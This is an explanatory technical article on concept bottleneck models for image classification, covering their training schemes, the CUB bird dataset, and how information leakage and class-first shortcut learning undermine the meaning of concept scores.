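# Information leakage and shortcut learning in concept bottleneck models, and the training objectives meant to prevent them

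## How a concept bottleneck model works and is trained

A concept bottleneck model (CBM) is a classifier with two stages. The first stage predicts concepts, which are properties that people have named in advance, such as the colour of a bird's wings or the shape of its bill. The second stage predicts the class, here the species, from those concepts alone. The layer that holds the concepts is called the bottleneck because all information from the image has to pass through it to reach the second stage. CBMs belong to interpretable machine learning, the study of models whose decisions a person can follow.

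In 2009, researchers were already classifying faces and animals using named attributes, but neural networks trained end to end, from pixels to class, soon became more accurate than those systems. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) revived the approach with deep networks and gave it its current name. By May 2026, *What's in the Bottle?* (Knab, Steinmann and colleagues, 2026) had surveyed more than 100 papers, over 80% of which deal only with images.

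All of this depends on each concept score measuring the concept it is named after, which can fail to happen in two ways. In leakage, the scores carry information about the class that the concepts do not express. The network can also recognise the species first and then output the concepts typical of it, without detecting them in the image. Neither failure necessarily lowers accuracy, and leakage often raises it, so the usual test scores are a poor way to detect these problems.

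### From image to species

An image $x$ has a species $y$ and true concept values $c = (c_1, \dots, c_k)$, where $c_i$ is 1 if concept $i$ is present and 0 if it is absent. The concept predictor $g$, usually a large image network, turns $x$ into $k$ scores, $\hat{c} = g(x)$. The label predictor $f$, often one linear layer, turns those scores into a predicted species. The whole model is $\hat{y} = f(g(x))$.

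A male American goldfinch has black wings, a yellow belly and a cone-shaped bill. Suppose a toy bottleneck uses these three features as its concepts, and $g$ outputs 0.1, 0.9 and 0.6 for a photograph in which the sun glares off the bird's wings. A linear label predictor multiplies these scores by a set of weights for each species and adds up the results. The weights are (3, 1, 1) for the goldfinch and (−1, 3, −1) for the yellow warbler. The warbler has only the second feature, the yellow belly. The goldfinch gets 0.3 + 0.9 + 0.6 = 1.8 and the warbler gets −0.1 + 2.7 − 0.6 = 2.0, so the model wrongly outputs "yellow warbler".

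A person who reads the three scores can find the mistake without knowing either species, because the wings in the photograph are plainly black. She sets the first score to 1 and recomputes the class scores. The goldfinch now gets 4.5 and the warbler 1.1, so the model correctly predicts goldfinch. This correction is called an intervention, which means replacing a predicted concept value with the correct one at test time and recomputing the class.

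Unlike an ordinary network, a CBM is meant to let users inspect and correct the concepts it uses to predict a class. Koh and colleagues motivated this with a medical example, in which a radiologist asks whether the model would still predict severe arthritis if it had not detected a bone spur. A network that predicts concepts alongside the class, as a second output, cannot be used to answer this question, because editing its concept outputs does not change the class prediction. Changing a concept score in a CBM shows how the model's prediction depends on that score, but does not establish that bone spurs cause arthritis. In Koh and colleagues' experiments, corrections mostly improved accuracy, though the size of the improvement depended on how they had trained the model.

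### Three ways to train the two parts

Training requires images with both kinds of label, species and concepts. A loss $L_Y$ measures the error in the predicted species, and a loss $L_{C_j}$ measures the error in the $j$-th concept. For yes-or-no concepts the usual choice is cross-entropy, which is small when the model assigns high probability to the right answer. Joint training minimises everything together, summing over the training examples $i$:

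$$\hat{f}, \hat{g} = \arg\min_{f,g} \sum_i \Big[ L_Y\big(f(g(x^{(i)})), y^{(i)}\big) + \lambda \sum_j L_{C_j}\big(g_j(x^{(i)}), c_j^{(i)}\big) \Big]$$

The number $\lambda$ sets the weight of concept errors relative to species errors. As $\lambda$ goes to 0, the scores are no longer trained to match the concepts, and the model becomes an ordinary classifier with a narrow middle layer. As $\lambda$ goes to infinity, the concept losses alone determine $g$.

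In joint training, the error signal from the species prediction flows back through $f$ into $g$. The optimiser can therefore shift a concept score in whatever direction helps separate the species, as long as the concept loss does not rise too much. Koh and colleagues presented this as an advantage because it lets training refine the model's version of a concept. Much of the later work on leakage starts from this freedom to shift concept scores.

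Sequential training first fits $g$ to the concept labels, then freezes it and fits $f$ to the outputs $\hat{g}(x)$. The species loss therefore never changes the concept predictor, but $f$ can still adapt to any regularities in the predicted scores, including their errors.

Independent training fits $f$ to the true concept values $c$, so its training inputs are all 0s and 1s. At test time, $f$ receives $\hat{g}(x)$, as it does with the other training methods, even though it was never trained on inputs of this kind. This mismatch lowers accuracy when nobody intervenes. When someone does correct a concept, the corrected value is the kind of input $f$ was trained on.

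The form of the concept score matters as well as the training scheme. An image network produces a logit, a real number $\ell$ with no upper or lower limit, which the sigmoid function $\sigma(\ell) = 1/(1+e^{-\ell})$ converts to a probability between 0 and 1. Logits of 2.2 and 4.6 become probabilities of 0.90 and 0.99, and thresholding at 0.5 turns both into 1. The label predictor $f$ therefore receives a clear difference between the two scores if it is given logits, a slight one if it is given probabilities, and none if it is given hard values. In the bird experiments of Koh and colleagues, the sequential and joint models passed logits to $f$.

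Later papers use short names for combinations of these choices. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) uses "hard CBM" for binary concepts with independent training, "soft CBM" for probabilities with joint training, and "logit CBM" for logits with joint training. Other groups threshold the scores inside a jointly trained model and compare that with soft versions, so "hard" in a results table does not always imply independent training. Knab and colleagues found that all three schemes are in current use and none is dominant.

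### The birds dataset and its 112 concepts

Most of the evidence on CBMs comes from one collection of bird photographs, known as CUB, which Wah, Branson and colleagues (2011) assembled from Flickr and described in *The Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 Dataset*. It contains 11,788 images of 200 species, with roughly 60 images for most species. Crowdworkers labelled each image with 312 binary attributes in 28 groups (belly colour, for instance, has 15 options) and marked the location and visibility of 15 body parts. The benchmark was hard when it was released, and the original baseline classified only 10.3% of uncropped images correctly.

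The attribute labels are noisy. Five workers marked the parts in every image, but only one, who was not a birder, judged the attributes. One worker may label a belly red where another would label it "rufous". Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) report in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* that each worker also recorded a certainty from 1 to 4, where 1 means that the attribute is not visible.

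To clean this up, Koh and colleagues took a majority vote within each species. If more than half of the crow images are labelled "black wings", every crow image gets that label, including those whose annotator said otherwise. They then dropped every attribute that was present in fewer than 10 species after voting, which left 112 concepts. The list in PyTorch Concepts' *Source code for torch_concepts.data.datasets.cub*, a data loader from a software library for such models, includes black wings, yellow belly and cone-shaped bill. Red wings and curved bills, which papers on CBMs often use as examples, were dropped.

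The resulting labels are class-level, meaning that all images of a species share the same 112 values. A goldfinch in drab winter plumage has the same labels as a bright summer male, and a bird photographed with its legs hidden is still labelled with a leg colour. Koh and colleagues called this an approximation that is mostly true for the dataset, and named occlusion and differences in sex and age as the exceptions. The approximation has since turned out to matter a good deal, because it lets a network get every concept right from the species alone. Their other dataset, of knee x-rays, kept instance-level labels, so two images of the same class can have different concept values.

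### The accuracy of the first models

For the bird data, Koh and colleagues used Inception-v3, an image network already trained on a large general photo collection, as the concept predictor and a single linear layer as the label predictor. For the joint model, they chose $\lambda$ = 0.01, which gave the best task accuracy among the values that kept concept accuracy high. Because the formula sums over 112 concepts, even this small $\lambda$ gives the average concept loss about 1.1 times the weight of the species loss.

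| Training | Label predictor learns from | Task error | Concept error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | True concept values, 0 or 1 | 24.0% | 3.4% |
| Sequential | Logits from the finished concept predictor | 24.3% | 3.4% |
| Joint | Logits, while the concept predictor is still changing | 19.9% | 3.1% |
| Ordinary network | No concepts | 17.5% | 9.3% (by probe) |

The concept error in the last row comes from a linear probe, a simple classifier fitted afterwards to the ordinary network's internal activations to test whether they contain the concepts. The task errors vary by 0.6 to 1.2 points (two standard deviations) over repeated training runs, so the gap between joint training and the other two schemes is real, but independent and sequential training are indistinguishable.

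A concept error of 3.4% means just under four wrong values out of 112 per image. That is good, but less impressive than it sounds, because most concepts are absent from most birds. Only about 10% of the values are "present", so a predictor that always answered "absent" would have an error of about 10%. The F1 score is harder to inflate this way because it accounts for both missed concepts and false alarms. The bottleneck models scored 0.92 and the probe scored 0.77.

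Joint training cut the task error by more than four points, and its concept error was no worse. Koh and colleagues concluded that there was no substantial trade-off between the two accuracies, although their plot for the birds shows some. They took low concept error as a sign that predicted and true concepts line up, but added in a footnote that a model exploiting spurious correlations could score well on a skewed validation set. When they fed the label predictor probabilities instead of logits, with the same $\lambda$, the joint model's task error rose from 19.9% to 22.4%, which erased more than half of the advantage of joint training. They suspected that the sigmoid made optimisation harder.

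On the knee x-rays, where the task was to grade arthritis from 10 clinical concepts, the bottleneck did not reduce accuracy. The sequential and joint models had a typical error of 0.418 on a four-step scale, compared with 0.441 for the ordinary network.

### Concept embedding models

Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues (2022) widened the bottleneck in *Concept Embedding Models* to try to close the remaining accuracy gap. A concept embedding model (CEM) computes two vectors for each concept from the image, $\hat{c}_i^+$ for "present" and $\hat{c}_i^-$ for "absent", together with a probability $\hat{p}_i$ that the concept is present. The label predictor receives the mixture $\hat{p}_i \hat{c}_i^+ + (1-\hat{p}_i)\hat{c}_i^-$. On CUB, each vector has 16 numbers, so the label predictor has 1,792 inputs, compared with 112 in a plain CBM. To intervene, a user sets $\hat{p}_i$ to 1 or 0, which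 selects one of the two vectors. Training is joint, and each $\hat{p}_i$ is replaced with the true value a quarter of the time to prepare the model for these interventions.

The CEM reached 77.1% task accuracy on CUB. A jointly trained model with soft scores got 73.0%, one with hard scores 67.1%, and a network without concept labels 73.4%. (These models use a different image network from that of Koh and colleagues, so the figures are comparable only with each other. Nor do values of $\lambda$ carry over: the corresponding weight here was 5.)

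Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues presented the CEM as a way to avoid the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. Parisini and colleagues argue that it favours accuracy, since a vector can store a great deal about the species beyond whether one concept is present. The architecture lends their argument some support. Both vectors depend on the image, so even after a user has corrected "black wings", the label predictor receives a "black wings" vector that differs from photograph to photograph.

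### Entropy, mutual information and conditional independence

Information theory provides a unit for measuring how much information a score carries. For example, a dataset might contain equal numbers of four species: the American goldfinch (black wings, cone-shaped bill), Scott's oriole (black wings, slender bill), the cardinal (red wings, cone-shaped bill) and the yellow warbler (yellowish wings, slender bill).

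The entropy $H(Y) = -\sum_y p(y) \log_2 p(y)$ is the average uncertainty about the species before anyone looks. With four equally likely options it is 2 bits, the equivalent of two well-chosen yes-or-no questions. Now let $C$ be the single concept "black wings". Either answer leaves two equally likely species, so the remaining uncertainty, written $H(Y|C)$, is 1 bit. The mutual information is the reduction:

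$$I(C;Y) = H(Y) - H(Y|C) = 2 - 1 = 1 \text{ bit}$$

The wing concept therefore contains half of the information needed to name the species.

The species $Y$ is conditionally independent of the image $X$ given the concepts $C$ if the image provides no further information about $Y$ once $C$ is known. In symbols, $I(X;Y|C) = H(Y|C) - H(Y|C,X) = 0$. Suppose the photographs are clear enough to determine the species, so that $H(Y|C,X) = 0$. The wing concept alone leaves $H(Y|C) = 1$ bit, so the difference is 1 bit and conditional independence fails. The wing and bill concepts together determine the species, so $H(Y|C) = 0$ and conditional independence holds. A concept set with this property is called complete.

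Knab and colleagues point out that CBMs implicitly assume such completeness. If a set of concepts is incomplete, the missing information about the class is either lost at the bottleneck, which lowers accuracy, or passes through it in the concept scores. The composition $f(g(x))$ allows both. It guarantees only that the predicted species depends on the image through the predicted scores, and a real-valued score for "black wings" can carry far more than the one bit in the true concept.

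## What information leakage is and how it arises

Leakage is information in the predicted concepts that the true concepts do not contain. In the four-species example, the true concept "black wings" carries 1 bit about the species. Suppose a model scores it at 0.90 for every goldfinch, 0.97 for every oriole and 0.05 for every bird of the other two species, whose wings are not black. Every score rounds to the correct value, but the scores also separate goldfinches from orioles. They carry 1.5 bits about the species, and the extra half bit is leakage.

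Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, gives formal definitions of two forms. Let $C_i$ be the true value of concept $i$, $\hat{C}_i$ the model's score or vector for it, and $Y$ the class. Task leakage means that

$$I(\hat{C}_i;Y) > I(C_i;Y)$$

and interconcept leakage means that, for some other concept $j$,

$$I(\hat{C}_i;C_j) > I(C_i;C_j)$$

The right-hand sides are needed because concepts are supposed to be informative. Birds with yellow bellies often have yellow breasts, so a "yellow belly" score that predicts a yellow breast is leaking only if it predicts it better than the true belly colour does. The "black wings" score above leaks in both senses. Goldfinches have cone-shaped bills and orioles have slender ones, so the score carries half a bit of information about bill shape, while the true wing concept carries none. Parisini and colleagues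 based their leakage scores, CTL and ICL, on these two differences.

The scores together cannot contain more information about the class than the image does, because the model computes them from the image. If the concept set is complete, the true concepts contain all the information about the class that the image does, so the scores together cannot contain more than the true concepts do. A single score can still contain more information about the class than its own concept does, because it can duplicate information that belongs to another concept. In the bird example, the wing score leaks even though wings and bill together determine the species.

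*Foundations of Interpretable Models* (2025) ties task leakage to the condition $I(Y;X|C) > 0$, meaning that the concept set is incomplete because the input contains information about the label that the concepts lack. This condition depends on the dataset, not on the model. A label predictor trained on true concept values cannot learn to use the missing information even when the condition holds, so the condition is a better measure of the potential for task leakage than of leakage itself.

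### How two scores can encode a class

*Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez, 2022) illustrates leakage with an animal classifier that has the concepts "fur" and "tail". Cats and dogs have both, so the true concepts do not distinguish them. If the model scores fur slightly above tail for cats and tail slightly above fur for dogs, the order of the scores reveals which animal is in the picture.

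A made-up example shows why joint training rewards this. Suppose there are as many cats as dogs, and the model at first outputs 0.95 for both concepts on every image. The cross-entropy loss for the two concepts is 0.103 per image. Both species get the same scores, so the label predictor can do no better than chance, and the species loss is 0.693. The model then lowers "tail" to 0.94 for cats and "fur" to 0.94 for dogs, which raises the concept loss by 0.011. A label predictor that multiplies the difference between the two scores by 500 gives the right animal a probability of 99.3%, and the species loss falls to 0.007.

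This exchange reduces the total loss for any $\lambda$ below about 65. Koh and colleagues used 0.01 for the birds and 1 for the knee x-rays. A very large $\lambda$ would not remove the incentive either, because a gap of 0.001 and a multiplier of 5,000 produce the same species prediction while adding a tenth as much concept loss. In practice, noise in the scores and any penalty on large weights limit the trick.

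In this simplified example, one score is enough to identify the animal, since a fur score of 0.95 always means a cat. Real scores also vary with things like lighting and pose. Suppose the sharpness of the photograph shifts both scores together by the same amount, across ten equally likely levels spaced 0.01 apart. Almost every fur score now occurs for both animals, so that score alone gives only 0.1 bit of information about which animal it is. Knowing which of the two scores is higher still gives the full bit. A definition of leakage based on individual scores therefore misses most of the leakage here.

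Someone who reads the scores 0.95 and 0.94 will conclude that the animal has fur and a tail. That is true, but it has nothing to do with how the model chose between cat and dog. Havasi and colleagues add that a supervisor can never be sure whether a concept's score is high because the concept is probably present or because the score encodes something else.

### One concept instead of ten

Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, tested for leakage by making the bottleneck far too narrow. They trained models on the knee x-rays with only one of the ten clinical concepts. They compared each model with an "oracle", a label predictor that receives the true value of the same concept. A model that relies only on its concept should do about as well as the oracle.

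| Training | Error with one concept (range over the ten) | Error with all ten |
|---|---|---|
| Joint | 0.44–0.50 | 0.42 |
| Sequential | 0.56–0.76 | 0.42 |
| Independent | 0.58–0.79 | 0.44 |
| Oracle (true concept values) | 0.59–0.80 | 0.16 |

The joint model does almost as well with one concept as with ten, and the choice of concept hardly matters. Concept 10 is among the least informative, with a typical oracle error of 0.80 in the arthritis grade, yet it gives the best joint model of all, with a typical error of 0.44, so most of the information that model uses to grade the knee cannot come from the concept.

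The size of the effect depends on $\lambda$, as Margeloiu and colleagues acknowledge. They kept $\lambda = 1$, which Koh and colleagues had used with ten concepts. If they also summed the concept losses, as in Koh and colleagues' formula, the total concept penalty in a model with one concept is roughly a tenth of that in the full model, which probably makes the leakage worse.

Margeloiu and colleagues judged that the sequential and independent models performed similarly to the oracle, and reasoned that neither has an incentive to learn the class before the concept layer. Their figures leave some room for doubt, because the sequential model beats the oracle by up to 0.09 on nine of the ten concepts and ties on the other, with standard deviations below 0.01. A predicted concept should not be more useful than the true one unless its score contains extra information.

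They also computed how strongly each concept influenced the predicted species in the bird data, and compared these influences with those in a model given the true concepts. The $R^2$ was 0.47 for the sequential model and 0.24 for the joint model, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

### Leakage without joint training

*Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues, 2021) showed that leakage can occur even when the class does not influence the concept predictor. The task was to decide whether a handwritten digit from MNIST, a standard image collection, is odd or even. The only concepts were "is a 4" and "is a 5", and every 4 and 5 was removed from the data, so both concepts were absent from every image and carried no information about whether the digit was odd or even. With equal numbers of odd and even digits, a label predictor that sees only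 the true concept values can get only 50% right.

They trained the concept predictor, froze it, and then trained a label predictor on its output probabilities. The resulting model classified 69% of the test digits correctly.

A network trained only on images that lack the concepts outputs low probabilities that still vary from image to image. Each probability depends on the image's distance from the boundary between "no" and "yes", so it carries some information about where the image lies relative to the others. In this experiment, the "is a 4" score had a correlation of −0.72 with the first principal component of the images, the direction along which they vary the most. That component alone predicts whether a digit is odd or even with 86% accuracy.

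*Towards Learning to Explain with Concept Bottleneck Models* (Lockhart, Marchesotti and colleagues, 2022) gives a simpler two-dimensional example. Four clusters of points lie at heights −2, −1, 1 and 2. The concept is present only in the upper two. The clusters at −2 and 1 belong to class A, and those at −1 and 2 belong to class B. Knowing the true concept doesn't help predict the class, because the upper and lower halves each contain one cluster from each class.

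A concept predictor that has learned to separate top from bottom might output the sigmoid of the height, which gives scores of about 0.12, 0.27, 0.73 and 0.88. Each cluster has its own score, so that one number is enough to recover the class unless it is rounded, which leaves only top or bottom. In Lockhart and colleagues' experiments, a nearest-neighbour label predictor reached an accuracy of 0.856 with soft (unrounded) scores and 0.495 with hard (rounded) ones. When they labelled the concept absent everywhere, as in the digit experiment, the accuracies were 0.981 and 0.474. They also repeated the odd-or-even task, with accuracies of 67.3% for soft scores and 50.5% for hard ones.

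How much leaks in this way also depends on the label predictor and the form of the scores. A linear predictor can place only one threshold on the score, so it could classify at most three of the four alternating clusters correctly. In another of Mahinpei and colleagues' synthetic tasks, a network reached 74.5% accuracy with three true concepts, 95.9% with unbounded predicted scores, and 89.5% when those scores were passed through a sigmoid. A network with direct access to the inputs reached 99.3%, so the unbounded concept layer had removed very little of the information useful for predicting the label.

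Based on these results, Mahinpei and colleagues warn that a model's score for "increased tremors" may predict Parkinson's disease well even if tremors and the disease are not strongly correlated in the data, because the score may encode something else about the patient.

### What makes a model leak

Soft scores make leakage possible, but the amount depends on how much the extra information would help the label predictor. Havasi and colleagues found that soft CBMs classify more accurately than hard ones because leakage lets them make up for two deficiencies.

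One cause of leakage is a concept set that is too small. Mahinpei and colleagues tested this with three independent random numbers, where the class was whether at least two of them were positive. The natural concepts are the signs of the three numbers, but their model received labels for only two. When those two signs agree, they determine the class, and when they differ, the class depends on the third. Knowing the true values of both concepts therefore allows at most 75% accuracy. The jointly trained model, which took seven nonlinear functions of the numbers as input, exceeded 90% for every $\lambda$ they tried up to 0.1.

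The scores for the other two signs contained information about the missing one, and each predicted it with an AUC of about 0.75. (AUC is the probability that a score ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance.) Supplying the third concept reduced the leakage, but every score still predicted the other two signs with an AUC between 0.63 and 0.67, although the signs were independent.

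The other deficiency is a concept predictor that cannot express dependencies between concepts. Most CBMs predict each concept separately from the image. A blurred photograph might be equally likely to show a cat or a lizard. The right probabilities are then 0.5 for "fur" and 0.5 for "scales", but exactly one of the two is present. Havasi and colleagues' hard models draw concept values at random from the predicted probabilities and average the resulting class predictions. When each concept is drawn separately, a quarter of the samples have both fur and scales and another quarter have neither, and neither combination occurs in the label predictor's training data. A soft label predictor receives the pair (0.5, 0.5) and can learn which classes usually produce it.

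Havasi and colleagues measured this on CUB, whose 112 concepts they consider complete, so missing concepts cannot be the explanation. Their best soft joint model identified the species correctly 82.7% of the time, and their hard model 79.5%. A hard model that conditions each concept prediction on the previous concepts reached 81.7%, closing about two thirds of the gap. The soft models used a linear label predictor and the hard ones a small neural network, so the comparison between soft and hard models is not perfectly clean, but the two hard models differ only in the concept predictor.

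Parisini and colleagues add a misspecified label predictor, meaning one that cannot represent the true relation between concepts and class. Suppose an animal belongs to class B if it has exactly one of two features, and to class A if it has both or neither. No linear rule on the true values gets all four combinations right. Joint training can get around this by moving the scores:

| True concepts | Scores | First score minus second | Class |
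|---|---|---|---|
| Both present | 0.9, 0.6 | 0.3 | A |
| Neither present | 0.4, 0.1 | 0.3 | A |
| Only the first | 0.6, 0.4 | 0.2 | B |
| Only the second | 0.1, 0.9 | −0.8 | B |

Every score still rounds to the correct value, and a linear rule now works, predicting class A when the difference is above 0.25. But the first score takes a different value in each row, so it encodes the second concept and the class as well as its own concept. The concept set here is complete, and the leakage comes entirely from the label predictor being too simple. This risk is common because many CBMs use a single linear layer for readability.

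Parisini and colleagues also list weak concept supervision among the causes, and the joint models of Havasi and colleagues illustrate this. With $\lambda$ = 1, the model identified 75.4% of the bird species correctly and predicted all 112 concepts correctly for 47.7% of the images. With $\lambda$ = 0.01, it identified 82.1% of the species correctly, but got all 112 concepts right for only 0.1% of the images. This measure is strict, because one wrong concept makes the whole image count as a failure, so the concept scores may still have been meaningful.

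### Embeddings and side channels

With one number per concept, a model must encode extra information in small differences in that number. A concept embedding model can encode much more. On CUB, it passes 16 numbers per concept to the label predictor, while the concept loss constrains only the single probability computed from the concept's two vectors. The vectors can vary in any way that leaves this probability unchanged without increasing the concept loss. *Measuring What Matters*, a 2026 benchmark study, compared architectures in a single training run.

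 The embedding model's CTL in *Measuring What Matters* (2026) was 0.098, compared with 0.052 for a plain CBM.

A side channel lets information reach the label predictor without passing through the concepts. The predictor computes $f(\hat{c}, \psi(x))$, where $\psi(x)$ is a set of features the model extracts from the image without any concept labels. Designers usually add a side channel because the concept set is incomplete and accuracy would otherwise drop. Espinosa Zarlenga considers it a direct route for leakage, and treats $\psi(x)$ as a shared representation that can contain information about the class and any of the concepts.

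Adding a side channel to carry information that the named concepts lack does not always stop that information from leaking into them. Mahinpei and colleagues added one unlabelled score to the two labelled ones in the task with three random numbers. The new score did not reliably encode the missing sign. Its AUC for that sign averaged 0.4, with a standard deviation of 0.4 over repeated runs, and the two labelled scores still predicted the sign with an AUC of almost 0.7.

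A side channel can also make leakage scores misleading. *Measuring What Matters* reports that an architecture called ECBM had by far the lowest leakage scores in its comparison, with a CTL of 0.0017 and an ICL of zero. They are this low because ECBM predicts the class from the image and not from its concepts, so it can do so without extra information in its concept scores.

### When the bottleneck is linear

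Many recent CBMs use a vision-language model such as CLIP instead of concept labels. CLIP is a pair of networks that turn images and phrases into vectors in a shared space, where matching images and phrases lie close together. The score for "pointed ears" is the similarity between the image's vector and the phrase's vector, or a learned linear approximation of it. A linear label predictor turns these scores into a class.

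Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, point out that such a model can collapse into an ordinary linear classifier, which they call the linearity problem. Let $z$ be the image vector, $W_c$ the matrix that produces the concept scores, and $W_f$ the matrix of the label predictor. The class scores are

$$W_f W_c z = W z, \quad \text{where } W = W_f W_c$$

Two matrices in a row amount to a single matrix, so the model as a whole is a linear classifier on the image vector.

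Suppose the image vector is $z = (z_1, z_2)$, the concept scores are $s_1 = z_1 + z_2$ and $s_2 = z_1 - z_2$, and the best linear classifier on the image vector uses $4z_1 + 2z_2$. The label predictor can reproduce this classifier exactly as $3s_1 + s_2$. If the concepts had different linear formulas, training would find different weights but arrive at the same classifier, as long as neither score was a multiple of the other.

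In general, the choice of concepts does not restrict which classifiers are possible if there are at least as many independent concept scores as numbers in the image vector. A smaller set of concepts does restrict them, so Tapli and colleagues' description of the concept layer as mathematically redundant is too strong for small sets.

Tapli and colleagues found that linear CBMs classified over 85% of images correctly on ImageNet100, a set of 100 object categories, whether the concepts were random strings of letters or terms from Roman law. They then put a ReLU, a nonlinear function that replaces negative numbers with 0, between two linear layers of the concept predictor so that the matrices no longer merge. With this change, accuracy on ImageNet100 was about 25 points lower with irrelevant concepts than with relevant ones.

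That is a clear improvement, but a nonlinear model with meaningless concepts still performed far above the 1% expected from guessing. Nonlinearity prevents the exact collapse but does not ensure that the scores mean what their names suggest. Koh and colleagues used deep nonlinear networks as concept predictors, and the joint models trained in the same way still leaked.

*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) also reports strong leakage in the label-free CBM, one of the linear designs that Tapli and colleagues criticise. It attributes the leakage to class information in the continuous concept scores.

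### Why random concepts preserve the classes

Wang and Paschke (2026) state a related proposition in *Concept Flow Models*. Suppose the image vectors have $d$ numbers each and the classes are linearly separable, meaning a linear classifier can tell them apart without error. If one replaces the concepts with random vectors, the classes remain linearly separable with high probability once the number of concepts is on the order of $d$.

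Each random concept measures the image vector along a random direction. Among $d$ random directions, almost certainly none is a linear combination of the others, so the $d$ scores are the same vector in different coordinates. The scores therefore keep all the information in the vector, and every boundary between classes in the old coordinates has a counterpart in the new ones.

Wang and Paschke tested this with phrases of one to five words drawn at random from an English word list. Their image vectors had 512 numbers. The table compares a CBM built on random phrases with one built on descriptions from a language model (the LaBo method) and with a linear classifier on the image vector.

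| Dataset | Number of concepts | Random phrases | Relevant concepts | No concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (objects) | 60 | 89.2% | 90.9% | 94.6% |
| CIFAR-100 (objects) | 200 | 68.5% | 71.0% | 77.5% |
| UCF-101 (actions) | 202 | 79.2% | 84.6% | 95.0% |
| TinyImageNet (objects) | 400 | 68.8% | 69.9% | 75.3% |
| CUB (birds) | 400 | 52.2% | 65.1% | 71.7% |

On three of the five datasets, relevant concepts improve accuracy over random phrases by less than three points. On CIFAR-10, far fewer than 512 random phrases are enough, presumably because separating ten easily distinguished classes does not require most of the image vector. On the bird dataset, relevant concepts add 13 points, but random phrases still identify the species about half the time, compared with 0.5% for guessing among 200 species.

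Yan, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Concise and Descriptive Attributes for Visual Recognition*, found that 512 random phrases classify CUB bird images as well as 512 attributes written by GPT-3, but 64 random phrases do much worse than 64 GPT-3 attributes. Srivastava, Yan and Weng (2024), in *VLG-CBM*, similarly conclude from theory that a concept layer can leak information before any training, and that limiting the number of concepts that contribute to each class helps control the leakage.

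Random concepts do not fit the definition of leakage perfectly. A phrase like "river bright stone" has no true value for a photograph of a warbler, so there is no baseline to subtract. In another experiment, on odd and even digits, Mahinpei and colleagues used random concepts that do have true values, defining each as the side of a random plane on which an image falls. With 100 such concepts, a label predictor reached 78.3% accuracy when given the true concept values (0 or 1) and 92.4% when given the soft predictions. The 14-point difference is leakage in the strict sense. The 78.3% comes from information about the class that the true concept values contain, even though the concepts have no meaning to a person.

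## Recognising the class first and reading off the concepts

If a concept predictor recognises the species first and infers the concepts from the species, it gives a goldfinch a high score for "black wings" whether or not the wings are visible in the picture. The literature has no settled name for this, and "class-before-concept shortcut" is only a descriptive label.

The network is using the shortcut if its "black wings" score depends on cues to the species, such as the bird's face, and would stay the same if someone changed the wings' colour in the image. This can happen without a separate step inside the network that identifies the species.

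### Why the concept loss rewards the shortcut

The class-level labels of Koh and colleagues are a function of the species, $c = t(y)$, where $t$ is a table with one row per species. Let $h$ be a network that names the species in an image. The concept predictor

$$g(x) = t(h(x))$$

gets every concept label right whenever $h$ gets the species right. If $h$ is right and fully confident on all training images, the concept loss is zero, which is the lowest possible value. Saralajew and colleagues describe this lookup solution in their audit of CUB.

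Some photographs leave the species in doubt. Cross-entropy is then lowest when each score equals the probability of the concept given the image:

$$P(c_j = 1 \mid x) = \sum_y p(y \mid x)\, t_j(y)$$

Suppose a photograph shows only a bird's head, and judging by the head, the bird is 90% likely to be a goldfinch and 10% likely to be a yellow warbler. If concept labels are assigned by species, and only the goldfinch is labelled as having black wings, then a score of 0.9 for "black wings" minimises the expected loss, even though the photograph shows no wings.

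This argument does not depend on the species loss $L_Y$, so sequential and independent training do not remove the incentive. Margeloiu and colleagues saw no such incentive in either scheme, but they based this on the knee x-rays, which have instance-level labels.

Their own results for the birds suggest otherwise. They made saliency maps, which mark the pixels that most influence a score. In the independently trained model, the map for "leg colour" misses the legs, and the map for "wing pattern" covers the whole bird. They caution, though, that existing saliency methods may be poorly suited to CBMs.

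The derivation shows that a lookup is among the best solutions, but not that training always finds it. If every part were visible and every bird looked typical of its species, genuine wing, bill and leg detectors would also reach zero loss. A network can also detect some concepts and infer the rest from the species.

### Why leakage scores miss it

No two species in CUB share the same 112 labels, so the true concepts determine the species and $H(Y|C) = 0$. Suppose $h$ never makes a mistake. The lookup model's outputs then equal the true labels on every image, $\hat{C} = C$, and both kinds of leakage vanish:

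$$I(\hat{C}_i;Y) - I(C_i;Y) = 0, \qquad I(\hat{C}_i;C_j) - I(C_i;C_j) = 0$$

Concept accuracy is 100%, even though the model has never looked for a concept.

Correcting the concepts does not reveal that the model recognises the class first, either. If $h$ mistakes a goldfinch for a yellow warbler, the concept predictor outputs the warbler's entire row. If a user then corrects every concept, the row becomes the goldfinch's, and a label predictor trained on the true concepts gives the right answer. Correcting only some of the concepts can produce a different mistake. In the four-species example, the warbler has a slender bill and wings that are not black, so changing only the wings to black gives the row for Scott's oriole.

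Rounding the scores to 0 or 1 removes the information stored in their decimals, but the lookup still works because, as Saralajew and colleagues point out, a row of 0s and 1s can identify the species.

Leakage can also occur without the shortcut. The model that encoded "cat" or "dog" in the order of its fur and tail scores might have detected both features correctly. A model can also have both problems. If it is unsure of the species and derives its concept scores from that guess, the scores will be soft and may reveal more about the species than the true concepts do. A leakage score would detect this extra information but not the shortcut that produced it.

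The shortcut becomes visible when a bird differs from its species' row in the table. In *SUB*, Bader, Girrbach and colleagues (2025) generated a picture of a Blue Jay with a yellow crown, and a CBM still output the usual Blue Jay concepts, including a blue crown.

### Hidden legs and winter plumage

Suppose a goldfinch stands in tall grass that hides its legs. The class-level label still specifies a leg colour. A detector that finds no legs can at best output that colour's frequency in the dataset, and the concept loss penalises this more than a confident answer inferred from the species. Because the image doesn't show the legs, a confident correct answer must come from other parts of the bird or from the background.

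A binary concept cannot take the value "not visible", which would be a more informative output. Koh and colleagues met the same problem when they simulated interventions, and corrected a concept only if the relevant part was visible. The inferred leg colour therefore goes uncorrected and continues to influence the predicted species.

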